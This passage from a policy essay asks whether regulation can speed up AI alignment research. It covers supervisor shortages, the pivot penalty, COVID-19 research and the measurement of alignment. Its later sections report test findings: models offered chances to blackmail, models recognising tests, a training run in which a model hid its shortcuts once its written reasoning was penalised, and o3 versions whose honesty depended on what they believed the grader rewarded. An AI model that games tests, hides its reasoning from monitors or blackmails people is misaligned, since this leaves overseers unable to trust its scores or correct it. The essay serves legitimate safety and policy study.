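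Barnes's complaint and the long queues are compatible if the field is short of experienced researchers. Newcomers need someone to choose a promising problem with them, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and tell them when to give up. Senior researchers can do this well for only a few people at once, and teaching takes time from their own research. Organisations therefore turn away good beginners while senior jobs stay unfilled. Some of the problem is slow and overcautious hiring, which is much easier to fix.

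A shortage of supervisors limits growth, and money can't quickly fix it. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors, each trains two people at a time, training takes two years, and a quarter of the trainees then stay as supervisors. After two years there are 150 supervisors, a growth rate of about 22% a year. If half the trainees stayed, the number of supervisors would double in two years, or grow by about 41% a year. Doubling fellowship budgets would raise these rates only if it bought more supervision or led more trainees to stay.

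Companies have an advantage in finding people to lead alignment teams, because some of the senior capabilities researchers they transfer already know how to run a team. These researchers still have to learn which alignment problems are worth working on. Inside those companies, a lack of computing power may limit alignment research more than a lack of team leaders, as it apparently did for the OpenAI safety team that received a small fraction of the computing power it had been promised. Nobody publishes enough figures to compare the two shortages. Money seems to be the least serious constraint for well-known organisations, though it may be more serious for smaller groups and researchers with unfashionable ideas.

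### Whether new researchers would arrive in time

Even the shorter training routes are slow. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), most programmes recruit once or twice a year, and many had closed applications for the coming winter by October 2026. Someone who missed those deadlines might start a three-month fellowship in the summer of 2027, finish in the autumn and find a job in early 2028. A doctorate takes four to eight years, according to Romer, and most students need four years of university first.

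Kokotajlo's forecast of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 leaves about two years to add alignment researchers, while the slowdown in Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040. Many AI researchers have expected a long wait even without a slowdown. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Many respondents would probably choose an earlier date today because progress has been fast since then.

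| Source of new researchers | Time until they start work | Useful if the deadline is the end of 2028? | Useful if it is 2040? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own staff | Weeks or months | Yes | Yes |
| Fellowships | One to two years | For a few months | Yes |
| New doctoral students | Four to eight years | No | Yes |
| New undergraduates | Eight to 12 years | No | Only if they start soon |

These delays begin when demand rises, which may be long after legislators start work on a law. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. If Congress passed a law with the same delay in the summer of 2027, it would take effect at the end of 2028. Companies might prepare early, but they would have time to do little more than move existing staff into alignment and give them more computers.

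If the deadline is 2040, policies that look useless on the short forecast become some of the best available. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, find that American public spending on non-defence research raises innovation and business productivity, but that the productivity gains become clear only after eight to 15 years. Money spent in 2027 on professorships and doctoral places in alignment could therefore produce results between 2035 and 2042. If the field could find enough supervisors, growth of 21% a year would turn 600 researchers in 2025 into about 1,100 by the end of 2028 and more than 10,000 by 2040.

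A government that doesn't know which forecast is right could start by expanding the supervision of new researchers, since that helps in both cases. It could pay experienced researchers to spend a year training others, or give them assistants and computing power on condition that they take on more newcomers. If the short forecast is right, this would help transferred engineers become useful sooner, which may matter a good deal unless AI systems can do most of the research themselves. If the long one is right, it would prepare people to train the next group.

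## The quality of work by researchers who change field

If there are only two or three years left to do alignment research, most of the people who join the field will come from other fields. Regulation will then speed up alignment research only to the extent that their skills carry over.

### How impact falls with distance from past work

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses 25.8 million scientific papers and 1.72 million US patents to study what happens when researchers change direction. It calls each change a pivot and scores its size from 0 to 1.

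To score a paper, they count how often it cites each journal and do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years. The score is

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a is the list of counts for the new paper and b the list for the earlier ones. The term a · b multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds up the results, while |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in a.

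Suppose an author's earlier papers cite journal A 80 times and journal B 60 times, and the new paper cites journal A 3 times and journal C 4 times. Only journal A appears on both lists, so a · b is 3 × 80 = 240. The lengths |a| and |b| are 5 and 100, so the pivot is 1 − 240/500 = 0.52. A paper scores 0 if it cites the old journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them. For patents, Hill and colleagues use the technology classes of the cited patents instead of journals.

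Three of their examples, all authors who published on COVID-19 in 2020, give a sense of the scale.

| Earlier work | COVID-19 paper | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly statistical models of crime | Forecasting the spread of the virus | 0.95 |
| Vaccines and immunity for HIV and influenza | Whether one vaccine would match all variants then circulating | 0.51 |
| Bat viruses and MERS, a related coronavirus | A better way to isolate the virus in the laboratory | 0.18 |

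Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' past work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the most distant papers. This pivot penalty appears in 93.5% of scientific fields and has grown steeper over time in most of them. It affects young and old researchers, large and small teams, and work with and without grants.

Patents show the same pattern, which matters for AI because companies often decide what their inventors work on. Investors also put a lower value on patents far from the inventor's earlier work, judging by how the company's share price moves on the day the patent is granted. An AI company that reassigns staff to a new field should therefore expect the quality of their work to fall too.

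The penalty depends on how far people move. When scientists switch between broad fields such as physics and biology, the average pivot rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, which Hill and colleagues associate with a 40% lower chance of a high-impact paper. A capabilities engineer who moved to a nearby alignment subject would probably lose much less, but one who moved into alignment theory could lose that much or more.

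The score is also less reliable for AI than for most subjects. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the database treats each year's proceedings as a new journal, so researchers can appear to change direction when they haven't. This may explain why three small computing fields are among the ten without a penalty, though the larger computing fields have the usual one.

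### Whether changing subject causes the drop

Researchers who change subject may differ from those who stay. Some leave because their earlier work was going badly, and they might have written weak papers in any field. Hill and colleagues therefore compared each person's papers far from their earlier work with the same person's closer ones. The penalty shrank by about a third among papers from 2010, and by 45% among authors who had published repeatedly in one journal between 2005 and 2010. Differences between the people who move and those who stay therefore seem to explain a good part of the penalty, but more than half of it remains.

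People may change subject just when they run out of ideas, so comparing a person's own papers doesn't fully show how the change affects the quality of their work. Hill and colleagues therefore used retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper as unreliable, as an outside event that pushes people to move. They compared 18,505 researchers who had cited a paper at least twice before its retraction, but had not written it, with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

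After the retraction, the first group's pivots grew by 0.037 relative to the comparison group's, and their chance of a high-impact paper fell by 0.7 percentage points. Among everyone who had cited a retracted paper even once, pivots grew by 0.025 and the chance fell by 0.4 points. People who had relied more on the discredited work pivoted further and had a larger drop in their chance of a high-impact paper, as one would expect if pivoting causes the drop.

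The retraction test is better evidence that moving lowers impact than of how much it does. Dividing 0.7 by 0.037 implies that a pivot from 0 to 1 would lower the success rate by about 19 percentage points, which is more than the 7.4% success rate of even the closest papers. Retractions probably also hurt these researchers in other ways, such as by casting doubt on related work they kept building on. A smaller test, with 843 researchers who had relied on psychology findings that later failed to replicate, also suggests that moving lowers impact, but it has the same problem to a greater degree.

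Capabilities researchers will probably lose less than the people in these tests. A retraction makes some of a scientist's knowledge worthless, whereas someone who joins an alignment team still knows how to train a model and find out why it is failing. But like the retraction group, reassigned staff don't choose when to move.

### How much a hundred newcomers would add

The table compares 100 papers by experienced alignment researchers with 100 by newcomers, assuming the two groups match the extremes in Hill and colleagues' data. The second row reduces the gap between the groups by between a third and 45%, because that much of the gap in the data disappeared when papers by the same person were compared.

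| Comparison used | High-impact papers by insiders | High-impact papers by newcomers | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 7.4 | 2.2 | 4.8% |
| The same person's papers | 7.4 | 3.9 to 4.5 | 5.6% to 6.0% |

Doubling the number of papers therefore increases the number of high-impact papers by 30% under the first comparison and by 52% to 61% under the second. The second comparison is the better guide when a company transfers some of its strongest people, as Anthropic says it has done. The first may be closer to what a government would get from an open call to anyone interested.

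Average quality falls in both cases, but the field still gains, provided the newcomers don't take up too much of the insiders' time. The gain would disappear if supervising them stopped insiders from writing 30 papers of their own in the first comparison, or more than 50 in the second. Since alignment is short of supervisors, the insiders' lost time could matter as much as the penalty.

The penalty should also fade for people who stay. The score compares a paper only with the researcher's last three years of work, so if newcomers keep writing about alignment, their new papers will soon be close to their past work. A few weak early papers matter little if the deadline is 2040, but they may be most of what newcomers produce if it is the end of 2028.

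High-impact papers are those ranked in the top 5%, so a field will have some even if it makes no progress. These calculations therefore wrongly count each one as a fixed amount of progress.

### Objections to measuring quality by citations

In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarise an anonymous evaluator's doubts about an earlier version of the study, including that the rewards of a pivot may come late because readers need time to notice an unfamiliar author. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition doesn't seem to explain it.

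The evaluator also suggested that journals' changing preferences could be responsible. If journals favour insiders, outsiders' papers will end up where fewer people read them. Hill and colleagues checked this by comparing papers that the same author had published in the same journal. The same-person penalty was 26% less steep in this comparison, so where a paper appears accounts for only about a quarter of it.

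Almost all of the preprints closest to their authors' earlier work appeared in a journal or other formal outlet within five years, compared with two thirds of those furthest from it. Reviewers may have rejected the remaining third because the work was worse or because they didn't trust the authors.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programs who want to change discipline are at a disadvantage even before they have a reputation to lose. A recommendation from somebody who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, which suggests that trust matters. Established alignment researchers could easily vouch for promising outsiders in the same way. But the students who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so the admissions committees'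 doubts were partly justified.

The evaluator also objected that journals are a poor stand-in for subjects. But the penalty remained when Hill and colleagues scored papers by the fields they cite, using 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals.

Citations are harder to defend as a measure of quality because they measure attention. Patents also cite papers less often when they are far from the researcher's earlier work, which suggests that these papers are less useful to inventors and that academic fashion isn't the only reason they get fewer citations. But a careful test showing that a popular monitoring method fails might save a company from disaster and still attract few citations.

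The evaluator also thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. Distant papers do combine sources that scientists rarely bring together, and a field stuck on a hard problem might accept many failures for one new idea. If that trade were usually worthwhile, distant papers should be overrepresented among the very best papers, but they are even rarer in the top 0.1% than in the top 5%.

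### COVID-19 as a test of sudden demand

The pandemic created demand for research on a new subject faster than any law could. By May 2020, 4.5% of new scientific papers were about COVID-19. In more than 80% of fields, the scientists who wrote about it were older and had stronger records than colleagues who didn't. Their teams were about 28% larger than usual and often included people who had never worked together. The early rush drew in many accomplished researchers, as the NIH's targeted grants did on a smaller scale.

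These papers were too new to judge by citations, so Hill and colleagues looked at how often each journal's past papers had become high-impact. By that measure, papers on COVID-19 did better than papers on other subjects that were equally far from their authors' past work. But the COVID-19 papers furthest from their authors' past work still appeared in weaker journals than the closest ones. Some of the advantage for COVID-19 papers presumably came from editors wanting papers on the topic, and papers on a fashionable AI safety problem could benefit in the same way even if nobody solves the problem.

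Outsiders may lose less when a subject is new. Among papers from 2020 on other topics, greater distance from a researcher's earlier work went with lower impact in 89.5% of fields, compared with only 59.5% among COVID-19 papers. Some of those fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so chance will have made the pattern less clear, but the difference is large. Nobody had decades of experience with COVID-19 in 2020, and nobody has decades of experience with AI agents that break out of their tests. Alignment newcomers may therefore have less to catch up on than somebody entering particle physics, though they would still lack experienced researchers' judgement about which problems matter.

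### What happened to the quality of clinical research

Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, directly assessed the quality of researchers' work. They matched 539 clinical studies of COVID-19 with studies of the same design from the same journals a year earlier, and scored both sets with standard checklists. Journals took a median of 13 days to accept the COVID-19 papers, compared with 110 for the others.

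| Type of study | COVID-19 | Earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Case series (score out of 5) | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort study (score out of 8) | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control study (score out of 8) | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Diagnostic study (share with low risk of bias) | 23% | 45% |

Part of the difference was unavoidable. One point on the case-series checklist is for following patients long enough, which 97% of the earlier studies and 57% of the COVID-19 studies did. That item explains about 40% of the gap in case-series scores, and nobody could have followed patients for a year when the disease was five months old. But the COVID-19 studies also did worse at choosing representative patients and recording what had happened to them, both of which researchers could have done properly even in a hurry.

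Prestigious journals had the same problem. *Following the science* examined four of the most prestigious medical journals in early 2020 and rated 33% of their COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, compared with 73% of their other papers. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* also found that COVID-19 papers in highly ranked journals were of lower quality than other papers.

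The evidence on clinical trials is more encouraging. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* (Smith, DeVito and colleagues, 2023) compared the registered plans of drug trials. Trials for COVID-19 were, if anything, more likely than others to have a control group and to assign patients at random. Smith and colleagues call their results inconclusive, and a good plan does not guarantee a good trial. Still, the results fit with those of Jung and colleagues, who found lower quality in a sample made up almost entirely of studies that observed patients without testing a treatment. Such studies could be done quickly, whereas trials had to follow an established design.

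None of these comparisons separates newcomers from specialists, so they are better evidence about haste than about changing field. A safety law with a short deadline would also make researchers rush. Alignment researchers could guard against hasty work by agreeing beforehand on standard designs, such as how to choose a control model or how many times to repeat a test before reporting that a method works.

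Haste can also lead too many researchers to pursue the same idea. Early, limited studies suggested that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine might help COVID-19 patients, and by the end of June 2020 one registry listed 230 COVID-19 trials involving it. According to Jung and colleagues, a later review found no evidence of benefit. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports widespread concern about waste in the pandemic research effort. Researchers were able to find out that hydroxychloroquine didn't work because recoveries are easy to count. A fashionable alignment method that didn't work could absorb effort for much longer, because its failure would be harder to detect.

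### Why companies chose quick projects

A larger reward can make companies choose worse projects even if their researchers are excellent. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives an example in which a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug that treats the same disease is worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because the first has already solved part of the problem. Society gains 13 if the vaccine comes first (10 + 3) and 11 if the drug does (6 + 5).

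A patient company with no rivals would start with the vaccine, since it expects to invent both. Now suppose a hundred companies are competing, and each can have either a 1% chance a month of inventing the vaccine or a 2% chance of inventing the drug. The expected reward from a month of work is 0.10 for the vaccine and 0.12 for the drug. Each company has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning the second prize, so that prize hardly affects its choice, and they all work on the drug. A bigger reward makes this worse by attracting more companies.

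Companies' choice of COVID-19 projects early in the pandemic fits the model. Vaccines made up 46% of new projects before 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19% afterwards. The late arrival of inexperienced companies explains only part of this fall, because the share choosing a vaccine also fell, from 76% to 51%, among companies that had already worked on vaccines and on drugs for infectious diseases.

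Bryan and colleagues estimate that 74% more companies would have worked on vaccines in the first half of 2020 if someone had assigned companies to projects for society's benefit. Racing accounts for a fairly small part of that shortfall. Most of it arises because a vaccine maker captures only part of its vaccine's value to society. Alignment has the same problem, since rivals can copy a successful method.

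If a safety law gave a large reward to the first company to comply, companies would have a similar reason to prefer a quick patch for one kind of misbehaviour to slowly trying to understand its cause. A general subsidy for alignment research would not help, because it would attract more competitors without changing which project pays best. Bryan and colleagues recommend subsidising the difficult projects or letting rivals work on them together. For example, frontier developers could work together on detecting models that behave well only when observed, though competition authorities would have to allow it.

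### New labels for existing work

The easiest way to enter a popular field is with something you already have. After 11 March 2020, the share of new COVID-19 projects that repurposed an existing drug rose from 36% to 53%. This was real research, since companies still had to find out whether the drug worked against a new disease, and some repurposed drugs looked promising, including the arthritis drug tocilizumab. But the increase shows how strongly a sudden reward attracts work that people can adapt without starting again.

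Researchers can also relabel a project, changing its description and little else. COVID-19 provides only indirect evidence about relabelling, because a drug company cannot pass off an arthritis trial as a COVID-19 trial without recruiting COVID-19 patients. An AI researcher faces no such obstacle, because so much AI work serves both capabilities and alignment.

Funders could use the pivot score as a rough check. If a team says it has moved from capabilities into alignment but its new papers score 0.05 against its old ones, the research has probably changed very little. That would be a reason not to count the team as new effort, though it would not prove dishonesty. Funders would have to avoid rewarding high scores for their own sake, because researchers who move furthest from their previous research tend to do the weakest work.

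### Why the vaccines came so quickly

Despite all this, the pandemic research effort had a major success. Vaccine development can take up to a decade, but American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines on 11 and 18 December 2020, within a year of the outbreak. Both use messenger RNA (mRNA), which the body's cells read to make a harmless piece of the virus.

*Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* traces the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 to decades of earlier research on stabilising mRNA and on the tiny fat particles that carry it into cells. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* points out that BioNTech and Moderna had each spent about ten years on research without a product on the market, which they could do because investors kept funding them. When the pandemic came, their scientists switched to a new disease but kept their methods.

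Governments also agreed in advance to pay for results. Under Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, officials agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once it had a working vaccine. Vaccine orders came to $29.2 billion, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. Some companies also received research money, including $955 million from the American government for Moderna's clinical trials and $445 million from Germany for BioNTech and Pfizer, according to *Perceptions of the safety, development, and approval process*. These programmes came after the drift away from vaccines that Bryan and colleagues measured, and they specifically rewarded the difficult project.

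Researchers responded to COVID-19 far more strongly than its market size would predict. Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation*, find that a disease with four times the market of another usually attracts about twice as many clinical trials, but COVID-19 attracted 4 to 26 times as many as its market size implied. They also find that the total number of trials rose by 38% in 2020, while trials for other diseases fell by less than 2%. Medical researchers therefore did much more work overall, rather than just moving it from one disease to another. However, the count includes the hydroxychloroquine trials, so it measures effort better than progress.

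The Economics Observatory suggests that the research response to the pandemic was so large because researchers had not yet used up the easy ideas about a new disease, and because many may have wanted to help or to make their names. Both reasons might also apply to alignment. Many AI researchers already worry about what they are building, so a law might move more of them into alignment than pay alone would. But a pandemic can kill people around the world within weeks, and a new licensing rule is unlikely to create the same urgency unless a serious accident comes first.

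Monitoring and interpretability are the most likely equivalents of mRNA research in alignment, and a law would probably get more from researchers who already know these methods than from a rush of newcomers. A government could also copy the advance orders for vaccines by promising to pay for a method that keeps a highly capable model honest. But that promise, like Arbel's tax credit for certified systems, would depend on a test that a deceptive model couldn't pass, whereas officials buying vaccines could wait for infection counts from a trial.

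## Whether regulators can measure progress in alignment

Nobody can measure alignment as directly as a vaccine trial measures infections, so a regulator would have to use a proxy, such as a test score. Companies would then work on whatever improved their results on that proxy, so the choice of proxy would largely determine what research a law produced.

### How a reward for one task can hurt another

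Employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure a worker's output and pay for that instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain that this can make sense because most jobs include several tasks, some harder to measure than others. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test results gives them a reason to drill for the test and neglect the pupils' curiosity. If curiosity matters enough, the school does better with a flat salary.

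Suppose a company has 100 alignment researchers and two jobs for them. One is to stop coding agents from cheating on their tests, which a regulator can count. The other is to find out how the company's models behave when nobody is watching, which the regulator can't measure. Progress on each job equals the square root of the number of people doing it, so each extra person adds less than the one before. If the company values both jobs equally, it puts 50 people on each. If a law then doubles or triples what the company earns from reducing cheating, it does best by moving people from the second job to the first.

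| Reward for work on cheating | People on cheating | People on unobserved behaviour | Progress on cheating | Progress on unobserved behaviour | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Doubled | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| Tripled | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |

Doubling the reward would increase progress on cheating by 26%, but it would reduce progress on unobserved behaviour by 37% and lower total progress. The regulator would see only the increase and might call the law a success.

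The loss is smaller if the law also leads the company to hire. Total progress recovers once the team has about 111 people, though the unmeasured job isn't back to 50 people until the team reaches 250. Work on one job might also help the other, for instance if learning why agents cheat reveals something about how they behave unobserved. But experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so in its first few years a badly designed law could set back the unmeasured work.

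### How Petri tests a model

Researchers now have a much better proxy for alignment than they had a few years ago. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software that uses AI models to test other AI models. A test goes through these steps:

1. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. For example, the model might run the email system of a fictional company, where it could blackmail someone to protect its own goals.
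2. An AI model called the auditor plans the test and acts out the situation. It writes the messages, invents software tools for the model under test, and makes up the results those tools return. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. The model under test, called the target, responds as it would to a user.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy).
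5. Researchers read the most worrying transcripts themselves.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models in 111 situations. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15, for models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, to about 0.44. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations and used two auditors and three judges from different companies, giving each model 1,086 scores. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Older models much more often lied to users about what they had done or gave answers that could help someone plan a terrorist attack.

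Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, draws an optimistic conclusion from such results in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026. Early in 2025, Leike was nervous enough to write a memo to colleagues because models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on tests and lying. By November, automated tests had shown the sharp fall in misaligned behaviour that Rinehart also cites, and some of the fixes were simple. For example, Anthropic added training examples and tasks to stop models working as agents from acting against the people they work for, and the rate of this behaviour fell to almost zero.

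Leike calls automated auditing a very imperfect measure of alignment but the best so far, and says it helped Anthropic choose its fixes. A measure like this makes some alignment research more like ordinary engineering, because a team can make a change and keep it if the score improves. Extra money and people should then produce progress, as Tegmark's argument requires.

The improvement seems to have continued. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Companies also act on such tests, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

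### Limits of Petri's scores

A legislature could not just require a Petri score below 0.1, because the scores are only meaningful for comparing models. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the situations that tempt it. It would score about 0.10 if a fifth of the test situations were tempting, and about 0.30 if three fifths were. To set a meaningful limit, the regulator would have to fix the list of situations, and companies could then train their models on that list.

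Models may also behave differently when they are tested. Anthropic rewrote its test situations to be more believable and added a filter that catches implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models showed signs of recognising a test. But some models then overlooked the chance to misbehave because the rewritten situations included so many routine details. A low score from those models is weak evidence of what they would do if they noticed the chance.

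Models can also respond oddly to made-up situations. In one set of tests, Anthropic planted evidence of corporate wrongdoing among the tested model's documents to see whether it would report the company. Some models tried to, even when the supposed crime was dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects they were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm.

Average alignment scores can improve without making the world safer. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned by several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. If a model misbehaves half as often on each task but people give it four times as many tasks, it will misbehave twice as many times. The Hugging Face break-in happened eight months after the 2025 improvements that encouraged Leike.

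Leike's largest reservation is about future models that do things people can't follow. Researchers can still understand what models write, so they can check whether the judge is right. Without that check, Leike expects improving the score to be like optimising for a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

Another measure on Leike's list has the same weakness. To study how people might supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, researchers have a weak model train a stronger one and calculate the performance gap recovered:

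(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 75% when taught by the weak model and 80% when taught with the correct answers, the result is 15/20, or 75%. This measure gives researchers a clear target, but calculating it requires the correct answers. Leike reports little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, despite much work on them, and these make up much of what people would want a superintelligence to do.

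### Safety tests that track capability

A score can also improve because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this happened with the tests researchers used at the time. It combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. It then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on safety tests, using a correlation that equals 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

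MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular tests of alignment with human preferences, had correlations with capability of 0.79 and 0.62. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these alignment tests were about as closely related to capability as capability tests were to each other. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as progress in safety "safetywashing."

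A tax credit based on MT-Bench would have rewarded companies for training bigger models. More capable models may really be better at doing what people ask, so the test could have been measuring something real, but the credit would have paid companies for improvements they would have made anyway.

More capability can also make a model look less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon, which GPT-2 was too weak to do.

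Ren and colleagues asked the designers of new safety tests to report how closely their scores follow capability. Wang, Han and colleagues did this for tests of AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, models judge from records of an agent's actions whether it behaved unsafely. The main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard knowledge test, but the models' ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of only 0.16. In fictional situations where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). Capability research alone would not have fixed that fault, so fixing it is a better candidate for a law to reward.

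Another problem with R-Judge's main score is that it gives no direct credit for recognising harmless behaviour, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time can still score well. If a share π of the records are unsafe, the program scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge that share is 52.7%, which gives a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 real models with usable results scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. A company paid according to this score could earn more by making its model answer "unsafe" more often, even when the behaviour is harmless.

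Different safety tests can also favour different models. Of the 18 models that completed three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B was the best at avoiding harmful tasks and the worst at recognising harmless records. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different behaviour, but a regulator who used only one test could reward the wrong developer.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty on a larger scale when they ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them about safety. Safety tests that supposedly measured the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, often the only test of social bias that companies report when they release a model, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

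This later work is somewhat encouraging for regulators, because it shows that researchers can measure some narrow kinds of safe behaviour separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated in AI agents, and that training aimed at safety reduced their vulnerability by much more than general improvement would have. Wang and colleagues also found that two separate tests of whether models comply with harmful requests agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge. Researchers have had much less success with a single score for safety as a whole.

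### Products and models that learn to pass

Volkswagen took advantage of a predictable test. From 2009 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The pollution controls worked properly during the test but much less well on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

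Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted what the software did in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but an AI developer could get a similar result by accident, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

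*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and Google did not use it for any product. Still, a regulator who measured only what the model admitted would have recorded a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

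A model may also learn to serve whoever is scoring it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing its task.

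| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Such a model could do very well on a regulator's test by working out what the regulator wanted, and the regulator could not tell from the score how it would behave without a grader. These versions had no safety training, so the figures probably exaggerate the problem in models that companies release. The experiment also shows that researchers can detect a fault that an ordinary score would miss. But they had to retrain the model to do it, and few regulators could demand that access today.

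### Disagreement about what counts as progress

Even with good tests, a regulator or funder would have to decide which research deserves support, and experts disagree about that. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Cheng points out that Anthropic's public roadmap of its main safety goals doesn't include one for alignment. Anthropic may have several reasons for leaving it out, but a company that had found a reliable target would presumably want to publish it.

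Some of the disagreement is about where the danger lies. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, accepts that most current models are pretty well aligned. People who think the hard part starts with much more capable models see better scores on today's models as weak evidence of progress. Leike is more hopeful, because researchers may be able to keep adjusting their methods as models gradually improve.

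Researchers also disagree about how much effort can achieve. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. He thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". His view supports the case for redirecting researchers, but it is a judgement, and nobody has measured the elasticity.

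Three projects might apply to the same fund. The first repairs faulty training tasks and will improve a model's score within a month. The second develops a way to read a model's internal activity and may not affect any score for years. The third tries to show that a popular monitoring method doesn't work, so if it succeeds, the models that rely on that method will look worse. A regulator who went by scores would fund only the first. A panel of experts might prefer either of the others, but its choice would depend heavily on its members.

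Researchers are trying to replace some qualitative arguments about training with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that such arguments dominate the discussion of why training makes some traits more common, and proposes a mathematical way to identify which training pressures are responsible. If this works for dangerous traits, a funder could check whether a project had removed the cause of a fault, as well as whether the fault appeared less often.

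Until then, regulators need staff who can follow the arguments. Petri saves them a lot of work, since a researcher can try a new idea with a few minutes of effort. Its second version produced 362 transcripts for each model. If each took 15 minutes to read, one person could read them all in about 90 hours, which is feasible even for the European Commission's 36-person unit. It is much harder to invent tests for a new kind of model, or to notice that a company has trained its model to pass an old test. A regulator that couldn't hire people who could do this would probably adopt the tests the leading companies already use.

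### Making the tests harder to game

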